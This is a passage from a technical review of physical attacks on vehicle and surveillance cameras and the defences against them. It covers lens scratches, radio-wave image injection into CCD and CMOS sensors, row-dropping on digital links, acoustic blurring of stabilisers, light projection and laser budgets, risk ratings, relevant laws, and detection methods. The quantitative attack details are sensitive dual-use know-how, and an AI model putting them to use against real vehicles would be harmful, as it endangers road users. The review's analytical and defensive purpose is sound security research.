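Software can find a fixed mark by averaging many frames, because the mark stays in place while the scene changes. Suppose the brightness of a pixel varies by 50 units between unrelated frames, and a blob lowers its average by 10. Averaging 100 frames reduces the random variation to 5 units, and averaging 2,500 reduces it to 1, so the blob stands out. *Removal of Image Artifacts Due to Sensor Dust* reports that several images from one camera can reliably reveal dust on its sensor, even if the settings change. The method should also find dots and strips. A film over the whole view has no edge, though it would shift the average colour. A scratch leaves no constant blob, so software would have to look for streaks that keep the same direction as different lamps pass.

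None of the teams tested its marks against a detector for dirty lenses. Zhou and colleagues came closest, running three existing blur detectors on one picture taken through their convex lens. All three found the blurred area, but a test on one picture doesn't show whether rain or mud would cause false alarms.

Washing removes dirt but not a scratch, and perhaps not a well-fixed sticker. Software can sometimes repair the picture. *Let's See Clearly* (2021) fills in the areas behind lens dirt with clean pixels from neighbouring video frames, and *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (Li and Cao, 2025) restores pictures taken through muddy or dusty glass. Scratches are harder to repair. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2023) note that phone lens protectors scratch easily by accident and that the resulting artefacts vary widely and sometimes include flare. Because accidental scratches happen so easily, an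 inspector who finds one has little reason to suspect an attack, but replacing the cover would remove the threat either way.

Against SLASH at night, two flare-removal programs reduced the shift in md4all's distance estimates only slightly, from 23.0 percent to 21.5 and 19.6 percent. They worked better by day but still left 30 to 45 percent of the shift. One of them also erased real headlamps. Retraining md4all on scratched images barely helped once the team designed new scratches for the retrained network. These scratches shifted its night-time estimates by −33.5 and +20.2 percent. A second camera could expose a false distance, but only if the software checks the two views against each other before combining them. The stereo camera evidently did not do this well enough.

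## Electromagnetic and acoustic interference with the camera

Radio waves can change a picture after the light has reached the sensor, while the picture is still a set of voltages in the camera's circuits. Sound can disturb the parts that stabilise the image. Neither attack needs a clear view of the lens, but in most radio experiments the transmitter was within a few centimetres of the camera.

### How a camera's wiring picks up radio waves

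A radio wave induces a voltage in any circuit it crosses. If a wire and its return path enclose an area *A*, a magnetic field of strength *B* that alternates *f* times a second induces a voltage of up to

$$V=2\pi f B A$$

A magnetic field of one microtesla, about a fiftieth as strong as the Earth's, oscillating at 50 megahertz induces a voltage that peaks at about 31 millivolts in a wire loop with an area of one square centimetre. Wiring picks up more energy at frequencies where it resonates, and these differ from one camera to another. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*, reviewed more than 80 studies and found that researchers usually look for these frequencies by trial and error, because the circuits are hard to model.

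The effect of 31 millivolts of interference depends on where it enters. Before the camera digitises the signal, a pixel's brightness is a voltage. If one volt corresponds to the full range from 0 to 255, an extra 31 millivolts changes the pixel by about 8 levels. On the digital link from the sensor to the processor, the receiver only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1. If their voltages are 200 millivolts apart and the threshold is halfway between them, 31 millivolts changes nothing, but more than 100 millivolts can turn one into the other. An attacker can therefore change the analogue signal gradually, but interference on the digital link has no effect until it is strong enough to flip bits.

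### Inserting pictures into CCD cameras

A CCD sensor sends its pixels one after another through the same amplifier, so the timing of interference determines which pixel it affects. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic exploited this in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2022). *GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 attack worked from up to half a metre and could disrupt barcode reading with changes too small to notice, but produced visible patterns only in the dark.

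GhostShot produces visible patterns in normal light by controlling the wave's amplitude (its strength) and phase (the point it has reached in its cycle). The camera's converter measures the voltage *f*<sub>s</sub> times a second, once for each pixel. A wave of frequency *f*, amplitude *V* and phase φ adds to pixel number *n* the amount

$$\Delta_n=V\sin\!\left(2\pi\frac{f}{f_s}\,n+\varphi\right)$$

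If the camera measures 20 million pixels a second and the wave has a frequency of 60 megahertz, three cycles pass between measurements. The interference therefore adds the same amount to every pixel, *V* sin φ, where *V* is its amplitude and φ is its phase at each measurement. The attacker can draw a picture by varying *V* during the readout. Shifting the phase by half a cycle makes the amount negative, so radio interference can darken a pixel, while a projector can't. In one example, the team wrote letters with an average brightness of 120 on a background of 181.

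The frequency has to be accurate. An error of 1,000 hertz would leave 20 horizontal stripes in each frame of a camera that records 50 frames a second.

To change colours, the attacker chooses a frequency that fits an extra half cycle between measurements (70 megahertz in this example), so that the wave raises one pixel and lowers the next. In a row of alternating red and green filters, this strengthens red and weakens green, or the reverse if the attacker flips the phase. Rows of green and blue filters work the same way. The attacker controls hue by setting the amplitude and phase separately for the two kinds of row. The researchers' equipment was too slow to control each pixel individually, so they couldn't choose how vivid the colours were.

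The researchers tested nine analogue surveillance cameras and six digital cameras, all in their original metal cases. They could inject colours into all 15, but found a frequency that worked for greyscale pictures on only one of the digital models. The interference could brighten the analogue cameras' pictures by 114 to 156 levels out of 255, and the digital cameras' by 41 to 103.

In most of the computer vision experiments, the team pointed one analogue camera at a monitor, with the antenna seven centimetres away. Two fire detectors classified 77 to 83 percent of the pictures correctly before the attack. Their accuracy fell to between 15 and 21 percent when the team injected flames into pictures without fire and stripes into pictures with fire. Three object detectors found 97 to 100 percent of the cars and all of the people injected into dark scenes. A cancer classifier's accuracy fell from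 66 to 40 percent, but it was weak even before the attack, since guessing would have scored 50 percent.

Forty volunteers did little better than chance at spotting the altered pictures, missing 54 percent of them and calling 30 percent of the genuine ones fake. The attack reached one metre with a directional antenna. The team also injected a false cancer pattern into the pictures from two microscopes. It saw no similar effect in CMOS cameras, and CCD cameras are now mostly specialist equipment.

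### Rainbow bands in a CMOS sensor

CMOS sensors are harder to control because many of them measure a whole row at once. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) still produced translucent red, green and blue bands in a CMOS sensor's picture. They placed an antenna five centimetres from the sensor's cable and transmitted a wave whose strength rose and fell tens of thousands of times a second.

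The bands appeared only at one precise radio frequency. Varying the signal's strength faster moved them further apart, whereas a lamp's stripes get closer together as it flickers faster. This would make sense if the rate of variation was approaching a multiple of the sensor's row-reading rate. The picture lost no rows, so Zhang and colleagues infer that the interference reached the analogue signal from the pixels. They did not establish the cause, and they tested only one model of sensor.

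Researchers filmed 93 street scenes displayed on a monitor, with and without interference. With interference, the share of objects detected fell by 16 to 21 percentage points for four YOLO detectors, by four points for DETR and by less than one point for Faster R-CNN. The YOLO networks were the smallest versions in their families, so their size may explain part of the difference.

### Lost rows on the digital link

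*GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) attacked the digital link instead. The link has some protection because each signal travels on a pair of wires with opposite voltages, and the receiver subtracts one from the other. Interference that adds the same voltage to both wires therefore cancels out. The team's measurements showed that strong interference affected the two wires unequally, so some of it remained and corrupted the data.

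The sensor sends each row as a packet with a checksum, a number calculated from the data and used to detect errors. The researchers found that the receiver on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, discards a row with errors it can't correct and writes the following row in its place. Raspberry Pi's engineers confirmed this, and one raw file recorded during an attack was 3,072 bytes short, or nearly four rows.

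A single missing row can change the colours of everything below it, because the processor relies on the alternating order of the filter rows. It then treats green readings as red and blue, and red and blue readings as green. A leaf with red, green and blue values of 40, 120 and 60 becomes roughly 120, 50 and 120, which is purple, and red areas turn green. The error continues until another missing row restores the order, leaving a coloured strip between the two gaps. Losing two neighbouring rows together causes no colour error.

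When many rows are missing, the bottom of the picture still contains rows from an earlier frame. If the packet that marks the end of the frame is also missing, the processor can mix in rows from the next frame.

An attacker close enough to receive the camera's radio emissions can use them to tell when each frame starts, and time the interference to choose where a strip begins and ends.

The attack worked on all eight systems in the study: three development kits, two dashboard cameras, a home security camera, an access-control camera and a phone. Its maximum range was 15 to 82 millimetres, depending on the camera. The 30-centimetre range in the paper's abstract came from a test on one of the kits and required a directional antenna.

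### Effects on object detection

Jiang and colleagues displayed 100 street photographs on a monitor and filmed them with three of the cameras, injecting one strip into each picture. They counted an attack as successful if at least one object disappeared, appeared or changed its label. The table gives the averages for the three cameras.

| Detector | Any of these errors | Object hidden | Object created | Label changed |
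|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 82.7% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 85.7% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.4% | 78.5% | 67.4% | 28.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5% | 91.5% | 80.4% | 42.4% |

The rates are high partly because a street scene contains many objects, and an error on any one of them counted. The paper also gives no error rate for repeated pictures without interference, though a detector might gain or lose objects in those too. In a separate test, the team attached a small transmitter to a dashboard camera in a vehicle. In selected examples from that test, Faster R-CNN missed cars and reported a person and a train that weren't there.

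Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, tested the attack on a real street. They took 94 pairs of pictures from a bridge, each with one picture taken normally and one taken while a probe two centimetres from the camera's cable caused interference. They scored the detectors by average precision, averaged over object types. Interference lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 16.0 to 10.9 percent, YOLOv8's from 26.9 to 21.0 and that of Co-DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 31.6 to 26.8. The scores were low even without interference, and many of the people and cars looked small from the bridge.

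Zhang and colleagues then retrained the detectors on undisturbed pictures, both their own and a set from the GlitchHiker project. After retraining, interference cut YOLOv8's score by more than half but Co-DETR's by less than two percentage points. The researchers attribute Co-DETR's resilience to its transformer design. The paper describes no separate set of test scenes, however. If the detectors were trained on clean versions of the attacked pictures, they may have memorized where the objects were.

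Detectors also rank differently in vulnerability from study to study. Faster R-CNN was the most vulnerable in the GlitchHiker tests, but it lost less than YOLOv8 after this retraining, and the rainbow bands hardly affected it. The results therefore don't support choosing one type of detector as a defence.

Other studies simulate the strips in software, which lets them cover more scenes and tasks. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. In *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (2024), performance on some tasks fell by more than half. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) studied traffic scenes, where the attack can shrink the area a model marks as drivable.

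Simulated strips are weaker evidence than real ones. Jiang and colleagues used simulated strips to plan targeted attacks, including one that made a detector label a traffic light as a stop sign, and reproduced a few of them with real interference. The real strips sometimes differed in colour from the simulated ones because the camera had adjusted its exposure or gain, which could change the detector's output.

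### From the laboratory to the road

Interference affected every camera in the GhostShot and GlitchHiker tests, so the basic vulnerability is probably common. The success rates are much less likely to carry over to real conditions. Jiang, Long and colleagues found that most published attacks require physical access or a transmitter close to the target. Many papers suggest that a stronger amplifier or a better antenna would extend the range, but few test this.

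In open space, an attack from ten times the distance needs a hundred times the power. Ren and colleagues' measurements roughly followed this rule, but only over short distances. At 50 megahertz the wavelength is six metres, so the antenna was well within one wavelength of the camera, where fields can weaken faster than the rule predicts. It is therefore risky to calculate the power needed for a long-range attack from tests at a few centimetres.

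Moving targets are even harder to attack because the energy that a circuit picks up depends on distance, angle and position. Attacks that require precise control therefore usually work only on stationary devices. None of the camera studies described here tested a moving car with a working driver-assistance system.

The 2026 review also warns that researchers can't meaningfully compare the distances reported in different papers, because the equipment and test conditions vary too much. It recommends reporting the voltage or signal-to-noise ratio at a fixed point, along with success rates over repeated trials. Several of the reviewers helped develop GlitchHiker and GhostShot, so they have little reason to understate what these attacks can do.

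### Sound and the image stabiliser

Some cameras have a stabiliser that compensates for shaking hands or vibration. A gyroscope measures the camera's rotation, and a small motor moves the lens or sensor to cancel it. The gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating mass, and sound at the mass's resonant frequency can shake it. The gyroscope then registers a rotation that isn't happening, and the stabiliser blurs a picture that would have been sharp.

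Ji, Cheng and colleagues used this effect in *Poltergeist* (2021). If the stabiliser follows the false reading exactly, the length of the blur in pixels is approximately

$$b=F\,\omega\,T$$

*F* is the focal length in pixels, ω is the false rotation in radians per second and *T* is the exposure time in seconds. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels and a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second, a 20-millisecond exposure produces a blur of 30 pixels. A one-millisecond exposure reduces the blur to 1.5 pixels, so the attack should be much weaker in bright light, where cameras use shorter exposures.

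Blur can hide an object by smearing the edges a detector relies on. It can also merge separate shapes into something resembling another object, which creates a false detection or changes a label. To target a particular error, an attacker can simulate different blurs, search for one that produces the error, and then choose a sound to match that blur. Jiang and colleagues followed a similar procedure for their targeted strips.

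The attack has no effect on a camera without a stabiliser. In cameras that have one, soft material around the gyroscope could absorb some of the sound. Software could also compare the gyroscope's rotation readings with the movement in the picture, although fast real movement can cause blur too.

### Shielding, filtering and repair

Ren and colleagues added metal plates, fibre, sponge and foil to a camera's existing case. All four weakened the injected picture, metal plates the most, but none removed it. Complete shielding is difficult because the sensor needs an opening for light.

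Jiang, Long and colleagues rate the robustness of shielding as low because an attacker can increase the power. They give the example of a shield that weakens interference by 40 decibels, which an attacker could overcome with 10,000 times the power. But the street and rainbow experiments used amplifiers of about three watts, and 10,000 times that is 30 kilowatts, far too much for a concealed portable device.

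A filter can remove frequencies that the camera's own signal doesn't use. GhostShot's waves usually have a higher frequency than the pixel signal, so Ren and colleagues propose a filter in front of the converter, but did not test one. Filtering a digital link is harder because the data also uses high frequencies. Optical fibre would avoid the problem by carrying the data as light, but would require an expensive redesign.

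The digital link already detects damaged rows, and better handling of those errors could prevent most of the colour change. For example, the processor could replace a lost row with a copy of the row two places above, which has the same colour filters. Only the replaced row would then be wrong, and the colours below it would be correct. Jiang and colleagues recommend better error handling but report no test of it. During their attacks, the Raspberry Pi's log contained many transmission errors, so counting these could also reveal an attack. Neither measure would help against the rainbow bands, which appear without any lost rows.

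Other checks look for signs of interference in the finished picture. Jiang and colleagues measured colour differences between pictures of the same scene. In one set, the difference averaged 1.12 normally and reached 3.97 during an attack, but a moving car's surroundings also change colour from frame to frame. Ren and colleagues tried two forgery-detection programs on their injected pictures, and one found most of them while the other mostly failed.

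### Watching the sensor's dark pixels

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented a detector that uses pixels light never reaches. Many sensors have such pixels under an opaque layer so that the camera can measure and subtract the signal produced in darkness. Their values stay almost constant whatever the camera is pointed at, but radio interference disturbs them.

The program calculates the standard deviation of the dark pixels' values in each frame and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The standard deviation averaged 1.5 in normal frames and 40.4 during attacks. The best threshold was between 3.0 and 5.8, depending on the sensor.

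The team tested four CMOS sensors. At the threshold where the rates of false alarms and missed attacks were equal, both were between 0.9 and 4.2 percent. The dark pixels reacted even to attacks that left barely visible strips. The check took 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi. Temperatures between 14 and 50 °C barely changed the normal readings, but a camera in a parked car can get hotter than that.

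At 30 frames a second, the sensor with a 2.7 percent error rate would raise a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds, so a camera would have to wait for several suspicious frames before reacting. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attack has almost no chance of escaping detection for 30 frames in a row, but they treat the frames as independent. If an attacker sends the same weak signal each time and it escapes detection once, it may well do so again.

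Most commercial sensors don't give users access to their dark pixels, so the researchers imitated them by covering ordinary pixels with opaque material. Covered and dark pixels have the same structure, but the method still needs to be tested on real dark pixels. Camera makers would also have to build the check into their products or release the dark-pixel data.

The detector may not work on CCD cameras, where an attacker can target individual pixels and could pause the signal while the camera reads the pixels that receive no light. It also wouldn't detect an acoustic attack, because moving the lens doesn't change the values of those pixels.

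## What distance, daylight and aiming do to these attacks

Most published light attacks worked over a few metres, in dim surroundings, on a camera that was still or moving slowly. The way light spreads with distance and the brightness of the sun explain much of this.

### The light budget

Manufacturers rate projectors in lumens, the total light they give off. Dividing the lumens by the area they cover in square metres gives lux. A 2,000-lumen projector spread over one square metre therefore adds 2,000 lux, which is four times the room's own light in a 500-lux office. Full midday sun gives about 100,000 lux, so the same projector would add only 2 percent outdoors. If a camera recorded sunlit white paint at 200 out of 255, the projection would raise the reading to about 204.

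*SLAP* gives the light level on a sunny day as only about 18,000 lux, which is closer to the level in open shade. Its projector emitted about 2,200 lumens but delivered 800 lux to a 60-centimetre stop sign two metres away, which suggests that almost 90 percent of the light missed the sign. The attack hid the sign from YOLOv3 in nearly every frame when the room light was 300 lux and the projector supplied 2.7 times as much. It seldom hid the sign when the room light was 600 lux and the ratio was 1.3.

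To keep the ratio of projected to ambient light at 2.7 when the ambient light is 18,000 lux, an attacker would have to put 48,000 lux on the sign. That takes about 14,000 lumens even if none of the light misses, and about 80,000 lumens in full sun. High-end projectors reach tens of thousands of lumens, so an attacker could target a sign in the shade with equipment built for large events. An attacker could not realistically target a sign in full sun with equipment they could carry.

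Concentrating the light helps. A 5-milliwatt green laser pointer emits only about 3 lumens, which would add 10 lux if spread over the whole sign. Focused on a spot one centimetre wide, the same light adds about 38,000 lux. Attackers can also use the sun, since the brightness of a mirror's reflection and the contrast of a shadow both scale with the daylight.

A lamp pointed into the lens also gets more of its light to the camera than a projector aimed at a painted surface, which scatters the light in all directions so that only a little reaches the camera. A 200-lumen flashlight with a 10-degree beam and a reflector three centimetres wide looks more than 400 times as bright as sunlit white paper to a camera in its beam. But the lamp fills only a small part of the picture, so the attacker has to rely on glare or the camera's automatic adjustments to affect the rest.

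### How light weakens with distance

At a fixed lens setting, doubling a projector's distance doubles the width and height of its picture, so each part receives a quarter of the light. The 800 lux that the *SLAP* projector supplied at two metres would fall to 200 at four metres and 32 at ten. A lens with a narrower beam would extend the range, and *SLAP* suggests long-throw projectors costing a few thousand dollars.

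A laser beam also spreads, but far less. If it starts with width *D*<sub>0</sub> and spreads by a small angle θ, its width at distance *r* is roughly

$$D(r)=D_0+\theta r$$

A laser beam that starts 1.5 millimetres wide and spreads by one milliradian (about 0.06 degrees) is about 5 centimetres wide at 50 metres. A flashlight's 10-degree beam would be almost 9 metres wide at that distance. For the same power, the laser puts nearly 30,000 times as much light on each square centimetre.

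As distance grows, the effect on the picture can weaken more slowly than the light does. When Domeke and colleagues moved their pulsed flashlight from two metres to eight metres away from an iPhone, the light reaching the phone should have fallen to a sixteenth. The change in the picture's median brightness fell only to about a fifth, from 60.6 to 12.6 units. The camera's processing compresses differences in brightness, so the inverse-square rule alone can't predict an attack's range. In the team's simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres.

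A lit sign looks smaller but not dimmer from further away, so the car's camera captures the pattern in less detail but at the same brightness. In their 2025 review, Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that an error usually has to appear near the car to cause hard braking or a collision. Nearby objects, however, fill more pixels and show more detail, which makes them harder to disguise with lasers, strong light or infrared.

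### Keeping a beam on a moving camera

An attacker can line up a lamp with a road sign once and leave it there. A camera on a passing car moves across the beam. If the car travels at speed *v* and the attacker stands a distance *h* to the side of its path, the beam has to turn at the rate

$$\omega=\frac{vh}{x^2+h^2}$$

where *x* is the distance remaining along the road. For a car at 50 km/h and an attacker three metres to the side, the rate is about 1 degree per second at 50 metres and 10 degrees per second at 15 metres. That sounds slow, but the laser beam in the example is so narrow that the lens would leave it after about 30 milliseconds at 50 metres and 3 milliseconds at 15. A bump that lifted the camera by three centimetres would also take it out of the beam.

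A wider beam is easier to aim but weaker, because doubling its width cuts the light reaching the lens to a quarter. At two metres, Domeke and colleagues turned their flashlight 10 degrees away from the iPhone and still changed its brightness by 41 units. An attacker can therefore aim a lamp by hand at close range, but a long-range laser needs a tracking system.

The table shows the conditions under which researchers tested the main attacks. A dash means there is no comparable figure. "Research models" are classifiers, detectors or depth networks that the researchers ran themselves, outside a commercial driving system.

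| Attack | Distance | Power or source | Ambient light | Vehicle speed | Aiming and timing | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantoms (Nassi and colleagues) | – | Projector or television | Any hour, best after dark | 25–29 km/h | Fixed picture | Commercial systems, moving |
| *SLAP* | Projector 2 m from sign; car 7–18 m | 2,200 lumens | 120 lux on the road | 10–15 km/h | Align with sign once | Laboratory and moving vehicle; research models |
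| Shadow (Zhong and colleagues) | – | Cardboard | Strong sun | – | Lasts until the sun moves | Outdoors; research models |
| Infrared laser on a sign (*Invisible Reflections*) | Laser up to 25 m from sign; car within 12 m | 26 mW; up to 226 mW by day | Up to 980 lux | 5–13 km/h | Aim at sign once | Laboratory and moving vehicle; research models |
| Infrared film (Zimmer and colleagues) | Torch 2 m from sign; car within 30 m | 12 W | About 1,000 lux | 10–30 km/h | Align with sign once | Moving vehicle; research models |
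| Blinding (Petit and colleagues) | LEDs 0.5–2 m from lens | LED or laser | Dark to 250 lux | Stationary | Aim at lens | Commercial camera, laboratory |
| False depth (*DoubleStar*) | Up to 15 m at night, 8 m by day | Two projectors | Night and day | Flying drone | Aim at two lenses | Commercial cameras and drone |
| FLASH (Domeke and colleagues) | 2–8 m | 2 W | Strongest in darkness | Parked | Aim roughly at lens; set pulse rate | Commercial cameras, parked car |
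| GhostStripe (Guo and colleagues) | Lamp close to sign | LED | Partly cloudy daylight | 10–30 km/h | Track the car; match its frame rate | Moving vehicle; research models |
| *L-HAWK* | Laser 50 m from car; patch within 15 m | Laser and printed patch | – | 5–50 km/h | Follow the lens; fit pulses to camera | Moving vehicle; research models |
| Radio interference (*GlitchHiker*) | 15–82 mm | Radio transmitter | Irrelevant | Stationary | Place antenna by camera | Commercial cameras, laboratory |
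| Scratches (*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*) | Contact, once | None | Day or night, with a headlamp in view | Camera still, target car moving | None after scratching | Outdoors; research models |

Of the tests in the table, only the phantom tests drove a commercial driver-assistance system towards the attack, and none of the tests exceeded 50 km/h. The distances are those that researchers tried, not physical limits. Attacks such as LightD, which alter only digital images, have not yet been tested under any of these constraints.

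### How reviews rate the risk

Kühr and colleagues rated attacks on the image pipeline with ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for managing cybersecurity risks in road vehicles. Their text refers to 35 attack papers, but their table of ratings lists 38. Each attack receives an impact score *I* and a feasibility score *F*, both from 1 to 4. The risk, from 1 to 5, is

$$R=\max\left\{1,\ \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{5\,I\,F}{16}\right)\right\}$$

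(The formula printed in the paper rounds too early and could produce only 1 or 5, but the paper's risk matrix matches this version.)

Feasibility comes from a points system in which fewer points mean an easier attack:

| What the attack requires | Points |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | 0 for black-box, 5 for gray-box, 11 for white-box |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for several experts |
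| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for purpose-built, 9 for several purpose-built items |
| Distance | 0 for under 100 metres, 1 for under 10 metres, 4 for under 1 metre, 10 for under 0.1 metres or remote |

A total of up to 13 points counts as high feasibility, and 14 to 19 as medium. For example, a black-box attack by an expert with specialised equipment scores 10 points before adding points for distance. At five metres the total is 11, which is still high feasibility, and at half a metre it is 14, which is medium. If the attack's impact is severe, its risk is 5 at five metres and 4 at half a metre.

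*I Can See the Light* and a laser attack on traffic lights received the highest risk rating, 5. *Rolling Colors* received 4, *GhostImage* 3 and *Invisible Mask* 1. These ratings leave out much of what decides whether a light attack works on a road, including ambient light, vehicle speed and the difficulty of tracking a moving lens. They also don't account for how many cars lack an infrared filter, though *I Can See the Light* depends on that filter being absent.

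The ratings depend partly on judgement. The standard does not prescribe a formula for combining impact and feasibility. Kühr and colleagues dropped the time needed to prepare an attack and replaced the standard's broader "window of opportunity" with the distance tested in each paper. They also gave targeted attacks a higher impact, although an untargeted attack that hides a pedestrian could be just as dangerous. A severe safety impact means life-threatening or fatal injuries, but most of the experiments measured errors in images, so the raters had to judge how a car would respond.

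For each attack, Zhang, Luo and colleagues traced how an error could pass from the sensor through detection, tracking and planning to a collision or sudden braking, but they did not score overall risk. They found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on a system that combines several sensors. They also note that misread signs cause harm only in particular situations. For example, a missed stop sign matters most when another car is crossing.

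These paths are informed opinion about what could happen, not measurements. Two experts independently drew up each one and then resolved their differences. Fifteen specialists later checked a sample, and at least 90 percent rated it correct or largely correct on each measure. But each specialist reviewed an attack they had written about or knew well, and only 53 percent approved of how the method represented uncertainty.

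Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, classified 48 studies of attacks on cameras, lidar, radar and combinations of them. Only 15 included real-world tests, and fewer covered varied weather. The researchers also propose combining an infrared laser attack on the camera with false lidar points, from 10 to 100 metres away. They tested this only by editing recorded data, which left out beam spread, haze, saturation and infrared filters. They write that car cameras have such filters, but some do not.

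### Incidents outside research

During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, demonstrators pointed lasers at police officers and surveillance cameras, partly because they feared face recognition. News coverage established that people used the tactic, but not how often it kept a camera from recording a usable face.

Lasers have also damaged cameras by accident. At the CES trade show in January 2019, a lidar on a demonstration car left permanent spots in the pictures from a visitor's camera.

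There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone causing a crash by using light to deceive a car's camera. The known cases are accidents, such as the Li Auto car that braked for a billboard, or stunts, such as the T-shirt that stopped Waymo's robotaxis. Deliberate interference with self-driving cars has used much simpler methods. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

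The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks don't happen. A projection or beam leaves nothing behind once the attacker turns it off, and investigators might need the car's original video to recognise the attack. Khan and colleagues cite 617 automated-vehicle crashes reported to the US road safety agency between July 2021 and May 2024, but that total covers crashes from all causes.

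### What the law prohibits

Many laws on lasers protect people's eyes rather than cameras. In the United Kingdom, the Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 makes it an offence to direct a laser at a vehicle if the beam dazzles or distracts the person in control, or is likely to. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence may not cover an infrared beam that affects only a camera, because nobody sees it, or a visible beam aimed at a car with no driver.

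Broader laws could cover attacks that don't dazzle anyone. Section 22A of the UK's Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it a crime to interfere intentionally, and without lawful authority, with a vehicle or traffic equipment where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. This offence could apply to projecting a pattern onto a stop sign.

Domeke and colleagues cite several US laws. Section 417.27 of California's Penal Code prohibits pointing a laser into a moving vehicle to harass or annoy its occupants, and the usual penalty is a small fine. New York's criminal tampering law and Texas's criminal mischief law cover interference with other people's property. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 33, covers disabling or tampering with motor vehicles with intent to endanger people or with reckless disregard for human life. It applies to vehicles in commercial use, which would probably include a robotaxi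 but not a private car on a family trip.

Phantom signs may be illegal even if no car responds to them. Section 21465 of California's Vehicle Code prohibits displaying an unofficial sign in view of a highway if it imitates an official traffic sign. That seems to cover a stop sign inserted into a billboard advertisement, however briefly it appears.

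## Defences that cover more than one kind of attack

Most of the defences described so far target one kind of attack. GhostBusters looks for projected signs, exposure rejection for pulsed light and the dark-pixel check for radio interference, while an infrared-cut filter blocks a single band of light. A car would need many of these, and a new attack might get past them all. Broader defences look for signs that several attacks share, such as cameras that give different distances for the same object or a car that moves oddly.

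### Comparing overlapping sensors

Distances measured by two cameras a known distance apart should agree with those measured by a lidar. A bright spot in one camera's image makes the measurements disagree, because the software can no longer match the pixels under the spot with those in the other image. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used such disagreements to identify which sensor is under attack.

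Their method compares two depth maps of the same view. One comes from a pair of cameras, and the other from the lidar or from a second pair that shares a camera with the first. The software expresses both as disparity, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between two pictures. It counts a pixel as inconsistent if the two values differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5 percent. It raises an alarm if too many pixels are inconsistent. The team set the limit on inconsistent pixels from clean recordings, for example so that 1 percent of clean frames exceed it.

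An alarm shows only that something is wrong with at least one of the three sensors. To find out which, the software compares several groups of three. The table shows the results for a car with a lidar and cameras A, B and C, where camera C is part of every group.

| Sensor under attack | Lidar, A, C | Lidar, B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Lidar | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
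| Camera A | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Camera B | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera C | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |

Each attack produces a different row. With a lidar and *n* cameras, the method can identify up to *n* − 2 attacked sensors, or one in this example.

The team tested the method on 1,000 sets of recordings from KITTI, a driving dataset, and simulated all the attacks by adding large, blurred bright spots to the camera images and false points to the lidar data. With the false-alarm rate set to 1 percent, the method detected about 99.9 percent of attacks and identified the attacked sensor in 98.15 percent of cases. A simpler check, which compared detected objects instead of pixels, detected only 60 to 67 percent of attacks.

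The spots were very large, with a radius of at least 187 pixels in pictures 375 pixels high. In a separate test, the method detected more than 90 percent of spots that covered 24 percent of the picture, but few of those that covered 5 to 15 percent. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the detector YOLOv3 still found most vehicles despite the smaller spots. But that is an average over all vehicles, and a small spot could still hide the one sign or pedestrian the attacker is targeting.

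In principle, the method should also react to a sticker, a scratch or radio interference that badly disturbs one camera. It can't detect light that falls on an object, because a sign under a projected pattern, a shadow or an infrared beam looks much the same to every camera and its measured distance is still correct. It also misses a phantom on a billboard, because the picture is flat and the lidar finds a flat surface in the same place.

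*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) rates overlapping cameras as effective against blinding because laser and LED spots are narrow. But a flashlight's beam is much wider and could dazzle several cameras at once, leaving too few unaffected sensors to identify the dazzled ones.

An attacker could also try to make the sensors detect the same false object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) emulated such an attack on camera and lidar by altering sensor data. On a road, the attacker would have to line up the camera and lidar attacks on a moving car.

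### Checking consistency over time

A system can also compare each frame with those before it. The simplest way is a majority vote on the label. If an attack fools the classifier in 30 percent of frames and the errors are independent, a vote over nine frames gives the wrong answer about 10 percent of the time. If the attack succeeds in 90 percent of frames, the vote is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. Voting therefore helps against brief flashes and drifting stripes, but it makes a steady attack more reliable. It would not help against the cardboard shadow that changed the label in all 220 frames.

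*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines voting with feature squeezing, which removes fine detail from the image; defensive distillation, which trains one network on the softened outputs of another; and an alarm for unusually uncertain predictions. On image sequences from highway, city, rain and night driving, the combination cut the attack success rate from 37.4 to 18.2 percent. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from voting.

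Other checks ask whether an object behaves as a real one would. A real sign grows steadily in the picture as the car approaches and doesn't appear from nowhere on an open road. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues built a system that detects and corrects wrong labels by reasoning about objects' fixed properties, their movement and their relations to each other. This should work best against phantoms and false objects, and less well when light disguises a real stop sign as a speed limit sign, because the sign still stands and moves like a real one.

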